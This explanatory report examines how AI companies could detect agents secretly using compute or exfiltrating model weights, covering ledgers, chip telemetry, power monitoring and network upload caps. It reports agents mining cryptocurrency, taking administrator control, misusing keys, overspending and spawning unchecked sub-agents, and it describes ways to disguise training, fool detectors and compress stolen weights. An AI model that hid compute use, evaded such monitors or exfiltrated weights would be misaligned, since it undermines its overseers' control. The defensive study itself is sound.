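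These ratings assume that the provider is recording another organisation's use of its computers. An AI company that runs its own cluster both uses the computing time and records it, and its agents may help with both. Renting chips makes the records harder to falsify, because an agent would have to break into the provider's systems separately to change the bill.

Shavit's scheme goes further and puts the record inside the chip. Shavit designed it for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, and presents it as an outline with unsolved problems. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies whatever model weights are in the chip's memory, and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy. The chip stores the hash where only its built-in software can write, or sends it to a trusted server and waits for confirmation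 before resuming. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

The owner keeps the full copies, along with a transcript of each training run. The transcript contains the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes. For each hash, the owner must provide a transcript of training that would have produced the hashed weights. A hash without a matching transcript is equivalent to an unexplained residual.

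The number of inspections needed to find a secret training run depends on the size of the run. An owner of 100,000 chips who secretly trains a model the size of GPT-3 in 30 days needs at least 121 chips running at full speed, or 0.12 percent of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one from the run. Inspecting one random chip therefore has about a 0.115 percent chance of finding the run. A 90 percent chance requires about 2,000 inspections in those 30 days, or about 24,300 a year. Shavit calculates that 60 a year would be enough for a run 400 times larger.

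Shavit says the scheme does not cover small training runs or fine-tuning. An AI company watching its own agents could do better, since it can read the log of every chip instead of a sample. It also has less need of physical inspections, which the scheme includes because a chip's owner can open it up. But even with every log, snapshots at Shavit's rate would often miss the fine-tuning run in the example. That run uses about 12 chip-days, so it would produce 1.2 snapshots on average, with a 30 percent chance of none. With a daily snapshot on every chip, the chance of missing the run completely would fall below one in 100,000. However, daily snapshots would cause more interruptions, and when one chip pauses during a large training run, the others may have to wait for it.

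### Spending alerts and personal baselines

Organisations can already buy simpler alarms, most of which track money. Two incidents in InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* show how late such an alarm can be. In one, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large machines, then duplicated the whole setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30 for work that other engineers thought a $5-a-month server could have done. Nobody had approved that sum, although the operator had given the agent the power to spend it. In the other, human thieves used keys stolen from a small agency, whose normal bill was $10 to $15 a month, to run up $14,000 of AI use in one day.

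Any sensible threshold would have caught a jump of that size, but the figures arrived too late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and sends budget alerts on the same schedule. The fine-tuning run in the example could start and finish between two updates. Amazon's activity log records a request for a new machine within minutes, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts on the request, before the cost appears. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* similarly expected that, for an AI system running on an organisation's own machines, the most visible signs of lost control would be spikes in chip use and hardware set up without authorisation.

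Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway that handles an organisation's requests to AI models and looks for unusual spending. Lu, Johnson and Kumar explain its two thresholds in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*. The gateway flags a session if it costs more than twice the amount that 95 percent of the account's sessions stayed below over the past 30 days, and is also among the most expensive 1 percent of sessions in the whole organisation. In Cloudflare's own traffic, the second threshold was $200, while most sessions cost well under $10.

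The second threshold keeps staff from chasing trivial sums, but it also excludes much of the unusual spending that the first would catch. To explain why fixed limits fail, Lu and colleagues describe an agent that always spends $5 on a session and then spends $50. Cloudflare's published thresholds would raise no alert for that session, because $50 is far below $200. The personal baseline also moves with the account's habits, so gradual growth in use comes to look normal. Lu and colleagues give no detection rate. Their tool flags accounts for a person to investigate but doesn't block them. Customers can also set a spending limit for each user, which does block further requests.

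### Whose job was it?

To show whether use was approved, a ledger must record who or what used the computing time, but agents often work under the login of the employee who started them. The security blog rud.is (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under the heading "The Agent That Deleted the Jobs". An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated review of past activity did not cover it either. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. The harm was deleted jobs rather than stolen chip time, but a ledger that recorded only the employee's name would have attributed all of the agents' work to that employee.

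Cloudflare's gateway can attach a verified user identity to every request, which ends the use of shared keys. An engineer at Flexport, a logistics company that tested the feature, said shared keys make it almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service. But if a coding agent runs under an employee's login, its requests still carry the employee's identity. A better approach to this problem, which InfoQ recommends, is to run each agent's work in a separate cloud account, with short-lived credentials that cover only what the task needs. The agent's computing then has its own line in the ledger. When agents start other agents, the company also needs a record that traces each agent back, through the agents that started it, to a person with the authority to approve the work.

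Without that separation, behaviour may still reveal an agent. Lu and colleagues observe that an agent that summarises support tickets every three hours has a very regular pattern of use, while a person's is less regular. A machine-learning engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* suggested watching for an agent that runs more and more code but saves less of its work. Neither source measured how accurate these signs are.

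A company also needs rules on what it has approved, because otherwise accountants have nothing to compare the scheduler log with. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems working on AI research inside a company could gather resources undetected. It recommends written rules on which people and AI systems may use the most advanced internal systems, and under what conditions, as well as two internal oversight bodies.

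### Use spread over many accounts

Bank customers sometimes split a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting threshold, which is called structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that AI developers could do the same with computing by using several accounts or providers. An alarm that examines each account separately, like Cloudflare's, is weak against this. Reconciliation across the whole cluster is stronger, because a hundred small unapproved jobs leave the same residual as one large job. It fails only if every account has its own valid quota, as with the thousand agents that all use their full quotas in one week.

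One reply is to group accounts by the person, project or agent behind them and set limits for each group. Another is to monitor the rate of use as well as the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* calculates that a training run of 10^26 operations, then the reporting threshold in the United States, would take about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A customer who used that many chips for 30 days at each of three providers would stay below the threshold at each one, but each provider could see that the customer was computing at the rate of a reportable run. For agents inside a company, the equivalent warning sign would be a sudden rise in the number of chips working at once for related accounts.

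Outside providers are harder to include because a company's ledger doesn't record chips that an agent rents elsewhere. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, much as banks do, and suggests that the scheme might extend to technology companies' internal computing. But an agent renting a few machines would fall far below any threshold meant for frontier training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists monitoring legal and illegal computing use as a research topic.

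### Unapproved work inside an approved job

This gap is the most serious because misused hours leave no discrepancy in the ledger if they belong to an approved job. ROME's mining ran on chips assigned to training, so the ledger would not have revealed it.

Approved jobs may leave a lot of room for unapproved use. Sheinberg and colleagues examined 7,399 jobs run at Princeton over ten days in the autumn of 2024. The cluster used only 29 percent of its chips' computing capacity, although people often waited hours or days for a turn. Half of the jobs kept less than 5 percent of a chip's processing units busy on average. Jobs that did nothing with their chips took up 2.82 percent of reserved time, and most of that time belonged to jobs lasting more than eight hours. If the 10,000-chip cluster were fully reserved and such jobs took up the same share of time, they would tie up almost 6,800 chip-hours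 a day, all counted as approved and enough for 23 of the fine-tuning runs.

A university cluster is probably a poor guide to an AI company's large training runs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median use of 98.4 percent and spent about 1 percent of their time at low use, which leaves little spare capacity for other work. Small jobs, which were far more numerous, spent most of their time at low use. An agent doing research would mostly run small jobs, so the spare capacity is where agents are most likely to work.

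Staff could compare what each job used with what its owner requested, but the requests are unreliable. At Princeton, only about a fifth of jobs ran for a time within a factor of two of the request, and a third ran until the scheduler cut them off. An alarm for jobs that exceeded their stated needs would go off constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a stronger check, running part of a declared job again. If the repeat takes one hour and the original took three, staff should find out what the other two hours were used for. This works only when the company has kept the code, data and settings, and it uses chip time, so staff could check only a sample of jobs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the verification of computing jobs and the less demanding approach of recognising the type of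 work from outside as unsolved problems. In the second approach, staff would use readings such as power draw and memory traffic to judge whether a chip is doing the work described for its job.

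## Can hidden training be recognised from chip readings and power draw?

A chip behaves differently when it is training a model than when it is running a finished one, and in tests researchers have told the two apart from outside with 97 or 98 percent accuracy. This could help check jobs that a ledger accepts because every hour has an approval. But most of the tests are designed for an inspector looking for any training, whereas an AI company has to find the training that nobody approved.

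### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass.

The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation and energy as running only the forward pass on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that this extra energy use is the hardest part of training to hide. Someone hiding a run can spread the energy use around or train less, but cannot change the weights without it.

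A high power reading is weak evidence of training, because a chip can also draw a lot of power when it is running a model to answer questions. The number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory doesn't reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio on an H100 chip for 286 configurations of work other than training, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the normal range for training. A monitor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

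Large training runs also make power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. Thousands of chips each work on their own examples, then stop to exchange results before any of them can continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips answering separate questions don't need to wait for each other like this. The chips draw more power while they compute and less while they communicate, and in a typical large run the cycle takes about a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of how to smooth these swings, reports that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, the swings reached tens of megawatts.

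The rhythm can be strong enough to show up on the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year-long record from Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which data-centre power rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook the pattern for grid instability.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own activity, and Rahman and Tajdari built a detector from nine of these readings, taken once a second. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting them does not measurably affect the chip's work or expose the model or its training data.

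The pair carried out 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, scientific simulation and idle chips. The detector is a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It uses 166 statistics about each 30-second stretch of readings, such as how much the power varied and whether memory use had levelled off.

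The forest was 98.2 percent accurate on runs outside its training data. Its detection rate was 98.9 percent and its false-alarm rate 3.06 percent, which would mean frequent false alarms on a large cluster. Shortening the stretch of readings to five seconds hardly reduced the accuracy. On ordinary work, the forest was also at least 99 percent accurate on chip models missing from its training data, so a company would probably not have to train a new one for each generation of chips.

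In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise the training. Over five rounds, they alternated between devising new disguises and improving the detector. A detector trained only on ordinary work caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every further run of that kind. But a real evader may invent a new disguise, so it is more useful to test the detector on a family of disguises left out of its training. When each of 20 families was left out in turn, the average detection rate was 92.2 percent.

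The detector's accuracy fell to its lowest, between 43 and 87 percent, when the person designing the disguise could study an earlier version of the detector. Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating a government agency and stealing its detector. It is more plausible inside an AI company, where an agent with access to the company's code might be able to read the detector or might have helped to write it. For a capable agent that is deliberately hiding, 43 to 87 percent may be a better estimate of accuracy than 98 percent. The company could improve its chances of detection by keeping the detector somewhere its agents cannot read.

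Detection also depends on accurate counter readings. Software reads the counters, so anyone who controls that software could report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this does not happen. To justify the assumption against an operator who owns the machines, they would need protected hardware for reading the counters, signed readings, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered the monitoring program. An agent usually has less control than such an operator. It is more like a customer who rents chips and controls their own programs but not the operating system underneath. This limit no longer protects the readings if the agent gains administrator control, as OpenAI's agents did on the machine beneath the package server.

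Measuring the whole computer's power can reveal some activity that the chip's counters don't record. Rahman and Tajdari also took this measurement, using a household smart plug, for 49 types of work on a desktop computer. With ordinary AI and scientific work, the plug's reading was about 68 to 80 watts above the chip's own. With four families of disguise, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy.

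Each test used at most eight chips, all in one machine. Runs on several chips were easier to recognise than runs on one, because the chips have to exchange data in characteristic patterns. The detector caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs on several chips, even when the disguise was new to it.

### Current at the board

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. This method does not rely on the chip's own reports, and software on the chip cannot falsify the probe's readings.

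They made 930 recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Another random forest sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, tested on models not used to train it. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55 percent of the time. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The current dips briefly while the weights change, probably because the update's speed depends more on memory than on calculation.

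Nearly all the useful information lay in fairly slow changes. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough, though a company would still need one on every chip it wanted to watch.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. For three of the disguises, the detector caught at least 99 percent of the runs without prior examples of the disguise. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the dip during an update raised that figure to at least 98 percent. This is encouraging, but they wrote the rule after learning which disguise the detector often missed, and did not test a disguise designed to defeat the rule.

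In both studies, the hardest case to detect was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights, so the update is brief and leaves less of a trace. It is also fast and needs little memory, so an agent with only a few chips might choose it even if it were not trying to hide.

A detector that is accurate in one laboratory may not be accurate in another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors to new recordings from the same model of chip. One detector, which had learned only from ordinary work, completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The other, which had also learned from disguised training, caught that run but labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. Kimpson's equipment and processing differed somewhat from the original, which may explain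 part of the failure. Even so, a company that installed either detector as published could have been badly misled.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson also tested a monitor that needs no examples of training. The operator first declares what the chip will do, which in this test was generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. The monitor learns from recordings of that work and then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

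With 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. Some of this training was disguised in five ways that were new to the monitor. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically about three seconds after training began.

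The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, though a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to six an hour on a working chip.

The monitor depends on two sets of reference recordings. The first is used to train it to recognise normal work. The second is used to set the alarm threshold, which Kimpson placed at the level that 95 percent of those recordings stayed below. If both sets omit a legitimate activity, staff will soon notice the false alarms. A monitor trained without recordings of an idle chip was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

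Training in the reference data does more harm because it produces no such warning. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold. The threshold rose, and the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run while raising fewer false alarms. The monitor would still have passed a check by staff using ordinary training, because it flagged more than 99 percent of such training. When training made up 7 percent of the recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal, the monitor failed to flag any of a later fine-tuning run.

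Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In another test, the idle recordings helped set the threshold but were missing from the monitor's training data. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. In this case, a check with ordinary training would have exposed the fault.

Kimpson recommends supervising the reference recordings and testing the monitor with training that looks as much like the declared work as possible. The recordings should also cover several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. If an AI company built its reference from routine operations, the recordings might already include an agent's unapproved training.

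### Power at the building

A meter on a building's power supply needs no equipment near the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how to use one to find the rhythm of a large training run. All their evidence on detection comes from simulated power readings, because companies do not release measurements from whole facilities. The training part of the simulation follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of grid stability that draws on published measurements. In that model, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real readings.

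The rhythm drifts, which makes it harder to detect. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so a hot chip or a congested network connection can change the length of the cycle for seconds or hours. A simple test looks for one strong, steady frequency. In the simulation, it detected 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was steady, 59 percent when it drifted slightly and 23 percent when it drifted more.

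To follow a moving rhythm, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates in each of 23 narrow frequency bands, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then compares each band with the median for that frame:

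contrast = natural logarithm of (strength of the band ÷ median strength in the frame)

The tracker looks for a path through the frames, choosing one band in each, that stays on strong bands without jumping around. It adds up the contrast along the path and subtracts one point for every band that the path moves up or down:

score = (total contrast − total bands moved) ÷ number of frames

A band 2.7 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 1, just enough to offset the penalty for moving one band. A training rhythm is strong in every frame and drifts gradually, so its path scores well. Inference also produces strong bands, but they appear at random, and a path that followed them would lose too many points by jumping between bands. The tracker reports training if the best path scores above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1 percent of simulated recordings without a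 large training run would exceed it.

The tracker detected every run when the drift was moderate and 96 percent when it was extreme. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Existing equipment may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), written by a company that runs such a cluster, describes a system that collects power readings from critical equipment every three seconds at best.

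Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding a run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95 percent of runs at 43 settings. Only one disguise seriously weakened it, and the strongest form of that disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. A large training run lasts for days or months, so a monitor can combine the evidence from many windows. Doing so detected 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent for each day-long run. Nearly all the runs still undetected after a day would probably have stayed hidden from this test however long it continued.

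This disguise makes training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with and without it, the strongest form needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. Another form needed 267 percent more and was also easier to catch, with every run detected within six hours. The model had only 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the most capable models, and nobody knows whether the figures would be similar at full scale. The extra computation may also deter an agent less than a company, since the agent does not pay for the chips. But the extra hours of chip use would be harder to keep out of a ledger.

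Building meters can also miss training that no one is trying to hide, because companies have other reasons to remove large power swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the American utility Southern Company limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a range that includes the training rhythm. The company with the 100-megawatt cluster wrote software that levels the chips' power draw, and reports that it removed the training pulses completely while slowing the work by less than 3 percent.

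That is far below the 93 percent in the simulation, though the two figures are not directly comparable. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a form of levelling, which did not defeat the tracker, but they had no measurements from a cluster like this one. If a battery levels the load, they suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, but this would not help when the chips themselves draw steady power. A company monitoring its own agents knows what smoothing it has installed, and an agent with a few chips could hardly install it across a whole cluster.

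In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for power draw rising and falling together at several substations. They tested the method on a simulated grid with three data centres. It might reveal a training run spread over several sites, but not an agent using a few spare chips.

### Estimating the amount of computation

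A company might also hope to use its electricity meter to check the total in its ledger. In a separate paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a check could miss. Their starting point is that

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overheads.

A power meter measures only the energy used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, where the chip stores the numbers and the voltage it runs at. Suppose the declared work could use anywhere between one and two units of energy per operation. An operator who runs it at one unit can use the same amount of energy for hidden work, and the total will still be within the range expected for the declared work alone.

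Using measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity when the inspector could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

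Even 0.059 is a large fraction for a company looking for small runs. On the 10,000-chip cluster in the ledger example, it comes to about 14,000 chip-hours a day, enough for at least 48 of the 290-chip-hour fine-tuning runs. The electricity total is therefore a much weaker check on the amount of compute used than a count of chip-hours. Its main advantage is that it would be harder for an agent to falsify.

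### How the methods compare

The table uses detection rates where the studies give them. The last column shows how small a run each method could reveal in principle.

| Method | Evidence | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | Smallest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips | 98.9%, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% | One chip |
| Board current, sorted by type of work (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 1,610 recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy across three types of work | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | One chip |
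| Board current, compared with declared work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours on one chip | 100% | At least 99.9%, but 0% with training in the reference | One chip |
| Building power (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96%, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day | 20% of the AI load, the smallest share tested |

Chip counters look like the most practical choice for an AI company, because every chip already has them and they can reveal small runs. Readings from probes on the board are harder to fake, but the probes are expensive to install everywhere. A company could install them on a random sample of machines and check that their readings agree with the counters.

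### When training is normal

If an inspector finds training on a chip that should only run inference, that is a violation. Some of an AI company's chips are similar, because they only answer customers' questions. Training on those chips would be suspicious whoever started it, so a detector on each one could raise a useful alarm.

On a research cluster, the same detector would raise alarms almost constantly, and nearly all of them would be unhelpful because they would correctly detect approved training. Approved and unapproved training use the same kinds of calculation and leave the same kinds of trace, so staff have to compare the detector's result with the job's approval to tell them apart. If a job was approved as an evaluation of a finished model but the chip appears to be training, staff have reason to investigate. This comparison covers some of what the ledger misses.

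A detector that recognises training doesn't help when the approved job is a training run. An agent could train a different model, or use different data, and the detector would correctly report training. Kimpson's monitor seems better suited to this problem, since its alarm means that the work differs from what the operator declared. But if the declared work includes training, the monitor's reference must include it too, and in Kimpson's experiments this stopped the monitor from detecting hidden training. An inspector would consider training in the reference to be contamination, but it would normally be there on a research cluster.

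A separate reference for each approved job might work better. The length of the training cycle depends on model size, batch size and how the work is divided among chips, so a different model might produce a noticeably different rhythm. None of these studies tested whether a monitor could tell one training run from another in this way. Researchers also change their experiments constantly, and each change could make the reference outdated. This may be manageable for long, stable runs, but an agent is more likely to be working among the small jobs.

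Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the run produced a new model. Kimpson's monitor reacted the same way to real training and to a run that threw away every update and so changed no weights. Staff would have to look at the job's code and saved files to find out.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise, because much of it is inference. The model has to generate many answers before any weights change. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured how long each stage took for a model with 32 billion weights. Generating answers took 49 percent of the time, or 58 percent when the answers contained long reasoning.

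Companies may also use different chips for the two stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that when the developers of the open model Olmo 3 did this, the chips that changed the weights were idle about 75 percent of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, while the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts. A monitor on one of the answer-generating chips would find inference, because that is what the chip is doing. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the ordinary training they tested, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

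### Small runs and look-alikes

Fine-tuning can take very little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of a Cantonese language model in two sizes, reports that the first stage of reinforcement learning took 11 chip-hours for one size and 33 for the other, though the second stage took far longer. On the 10,000-chip cluster, 11 chip-hours is less than 0.005 percent of a day's capacity.

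A building's power meter is unlikely to reveal an agent fine-tuning a model on 100 chips out of 10,000. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, one large job made up 90 percent of the AI load at its peak. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, each with a little over 1 percent of the load, ran whether or not the large job was training. The researchers set the alarm threshold with these small jobs running, so that they would seldom trigger it. The agent's run would look much like one of these small jobs.

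Other activities can also produce a rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, and inference in large batches, such as when a company runs thousands of test questions through a model, as AI companies often do. Equipment can produce rhythms too. On a single A100, the chip's own power management caused a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, within the range that the tracker searches. On a much larger scale, Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a two-hour oscillation in a part of Virginia with many data centres, which the owner of one facility traced to its backup power supplies.

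Researchers who search for gravitational waves keep a list of known disturbances from their instruments and ignore signals that match. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector could keep a similar list for each building. However, anyone who knew the list could try to make a training run match an entry. For an AI company, the scheduler log would probably be more useful, since it shows whether a batch of test questions was running at the time.

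An agent that runs extra copies of itself poses a different problem, because it is not training anything. If the copies run on chips approved for inference, the chips' readings may look normal. But on chips that the scheduler lists as idle, a rise in power or memory use would show that something was running, and staff would not need to work out whether it was training.

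## What do limits on outbound network traffic stop and reveal?

An agent has to use the company's network to copy a model to another site, direct a rented server or pass on a password, though it can misuse chips without sending any data out. Companies can control this traffic in four layers by blocking most destinations, routing permitted traffic through their own server, recording what each agent sends, and limiting the total amount that can leave.

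### The four layers

The first layer is an allowlist, a short list of approved destinations. The firewall blocks outbound connections to anywhere else. If it also reports the blocked attempts, the allowlist works as a tripwire, because software that doesn't need the internet should seldom try to reach it. But an allowlist protects only the machines behind it. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, some of the company's autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes and others did not. The safeguards for the most widely used agents included a list of permitted websites.

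Agents often need software packages and web pages. A company can run a package mirror (an internal server that supplies copies of public software) or a proxy (a server that makes web requests on an agent's behalf) instead of letting agents contact public sites directly. Either one can refuse certain kinds of request, such as uploads, so this layer, too, is mainly a barrier. It is also a convenient place to keep records, since the permitted traffic passes through it.

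The third layer is a log of which agent contacted which destination, when, and how much data it sent. The log alerts staff only if they add a rule, such as an alarm when an agent contacts a new destination or sends far more data than usual. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the log typically shows where data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained. The log also has to distinguish between agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many research workloads used the same credential for the package server, so a login record alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads during its repairs in early July.

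The last layer is a cap on total bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave each second or each day. A cap slows outgoing data but doesn't stop it. It can also help reveal unsanctioned transfers, because traffic close to the limit at a quiet hour needs an explanation.

| Layer | Barrier or tripwire | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Barrier; also a tripwire if staff review refused connections | Misuse of an approved destination |
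| Proxy or package mirror | Mainly a barrier | Harmful requests of a permitted kind, and flaws in the server itself |
| Log of destination and volume by agent | Tripwire, once it has an alarm rule | Small transfers to familiar destinations |
| Bandwidth cap | Barrier to speed; also a tripwire if traffic nears the limit | Anything small |

Blocking outbound traffic makes monitoring more useful. If a cluster blocks all outbound connections by default, somebody has approved each remaining route, so an unexpected connection is much easier to notice.

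### How long a theft would take

The effect of a cap follows from one division:

time = size ÷ permitted rate

One terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a frontier model, is 8×10^12 bits. Sending it out of a network at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10^6 bits) per second, it takes about 93 days.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
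|---|---|---|---|
| A password | 1 kilobyte | 8 microseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| A small add-on to a model, made by light fine-tuning | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Weights shrunk 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Weights shrunk 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 5.8 days |
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed capping uploads because model weights are unusually large and would therefore take a long time to send out. If the cap is on a data centre's only outside connection, even someone who controls every chip cannot send data out faster than the cap allows. Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that this could fairly cheaply stop all theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60 percent chance that upload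 limits, together with compression of the model's answers, would be a useful defence.

The shrunken weights in the table are a serious problem for this approach. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. A company that sets its cap by the full size of its weights may have much less time than it thinks.

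A cap on outbound traffic does almost nothing to stop an agent from sending passwords, short messages or commands. An agent could direct a rented server with a few kilobytes of text, and if that server downloaded an openly available model, the download would not cross the company's network. A stolen key can also give access to a model without moving its weights. The rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how, in April, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that worked for several Anthropic models. They could reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although no weights left the company.

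Other controls are better suited than outbound limits to dealing with stolen keys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. The company also requires a new login every hour for its most powerful cloud accounts. But these rules protect only Anthropic's own systems, so they would not help when an agent uses a key to someone else's service, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

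### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Thefts of model weights differ in how much time they leave for a response. A fast theft is over before people can act. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so staff can stop it if they notice. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models overtake the stolen model before it finishes.

A cap on outbound traffic can slow a fast theft to a moderate pace, but the company still depends on its monitoring and response to detect and stop it. The cap has to limit total traffic across all routes, since a thief who controlled many servers could otherwise combine their separate allowances.

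OpenAI's delays in July show roughly how much data could leave at different connection speeds, though OpenAI does not report that its agents tried to take weights. The company began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. In that time, a connection of 1 gigabit a second could have carried a terabyte of weights more than twice. At 1 megabit a second, it could have carried only 2.5 gigabytes, or 0.25 percent of the weights. But 11 days had passed since the agents got back online, long enough for about 119 gigabytes to leave at the slower rate. That is 12 percent of the full weights, or all of them if the thief had first made them 16 times smaller.

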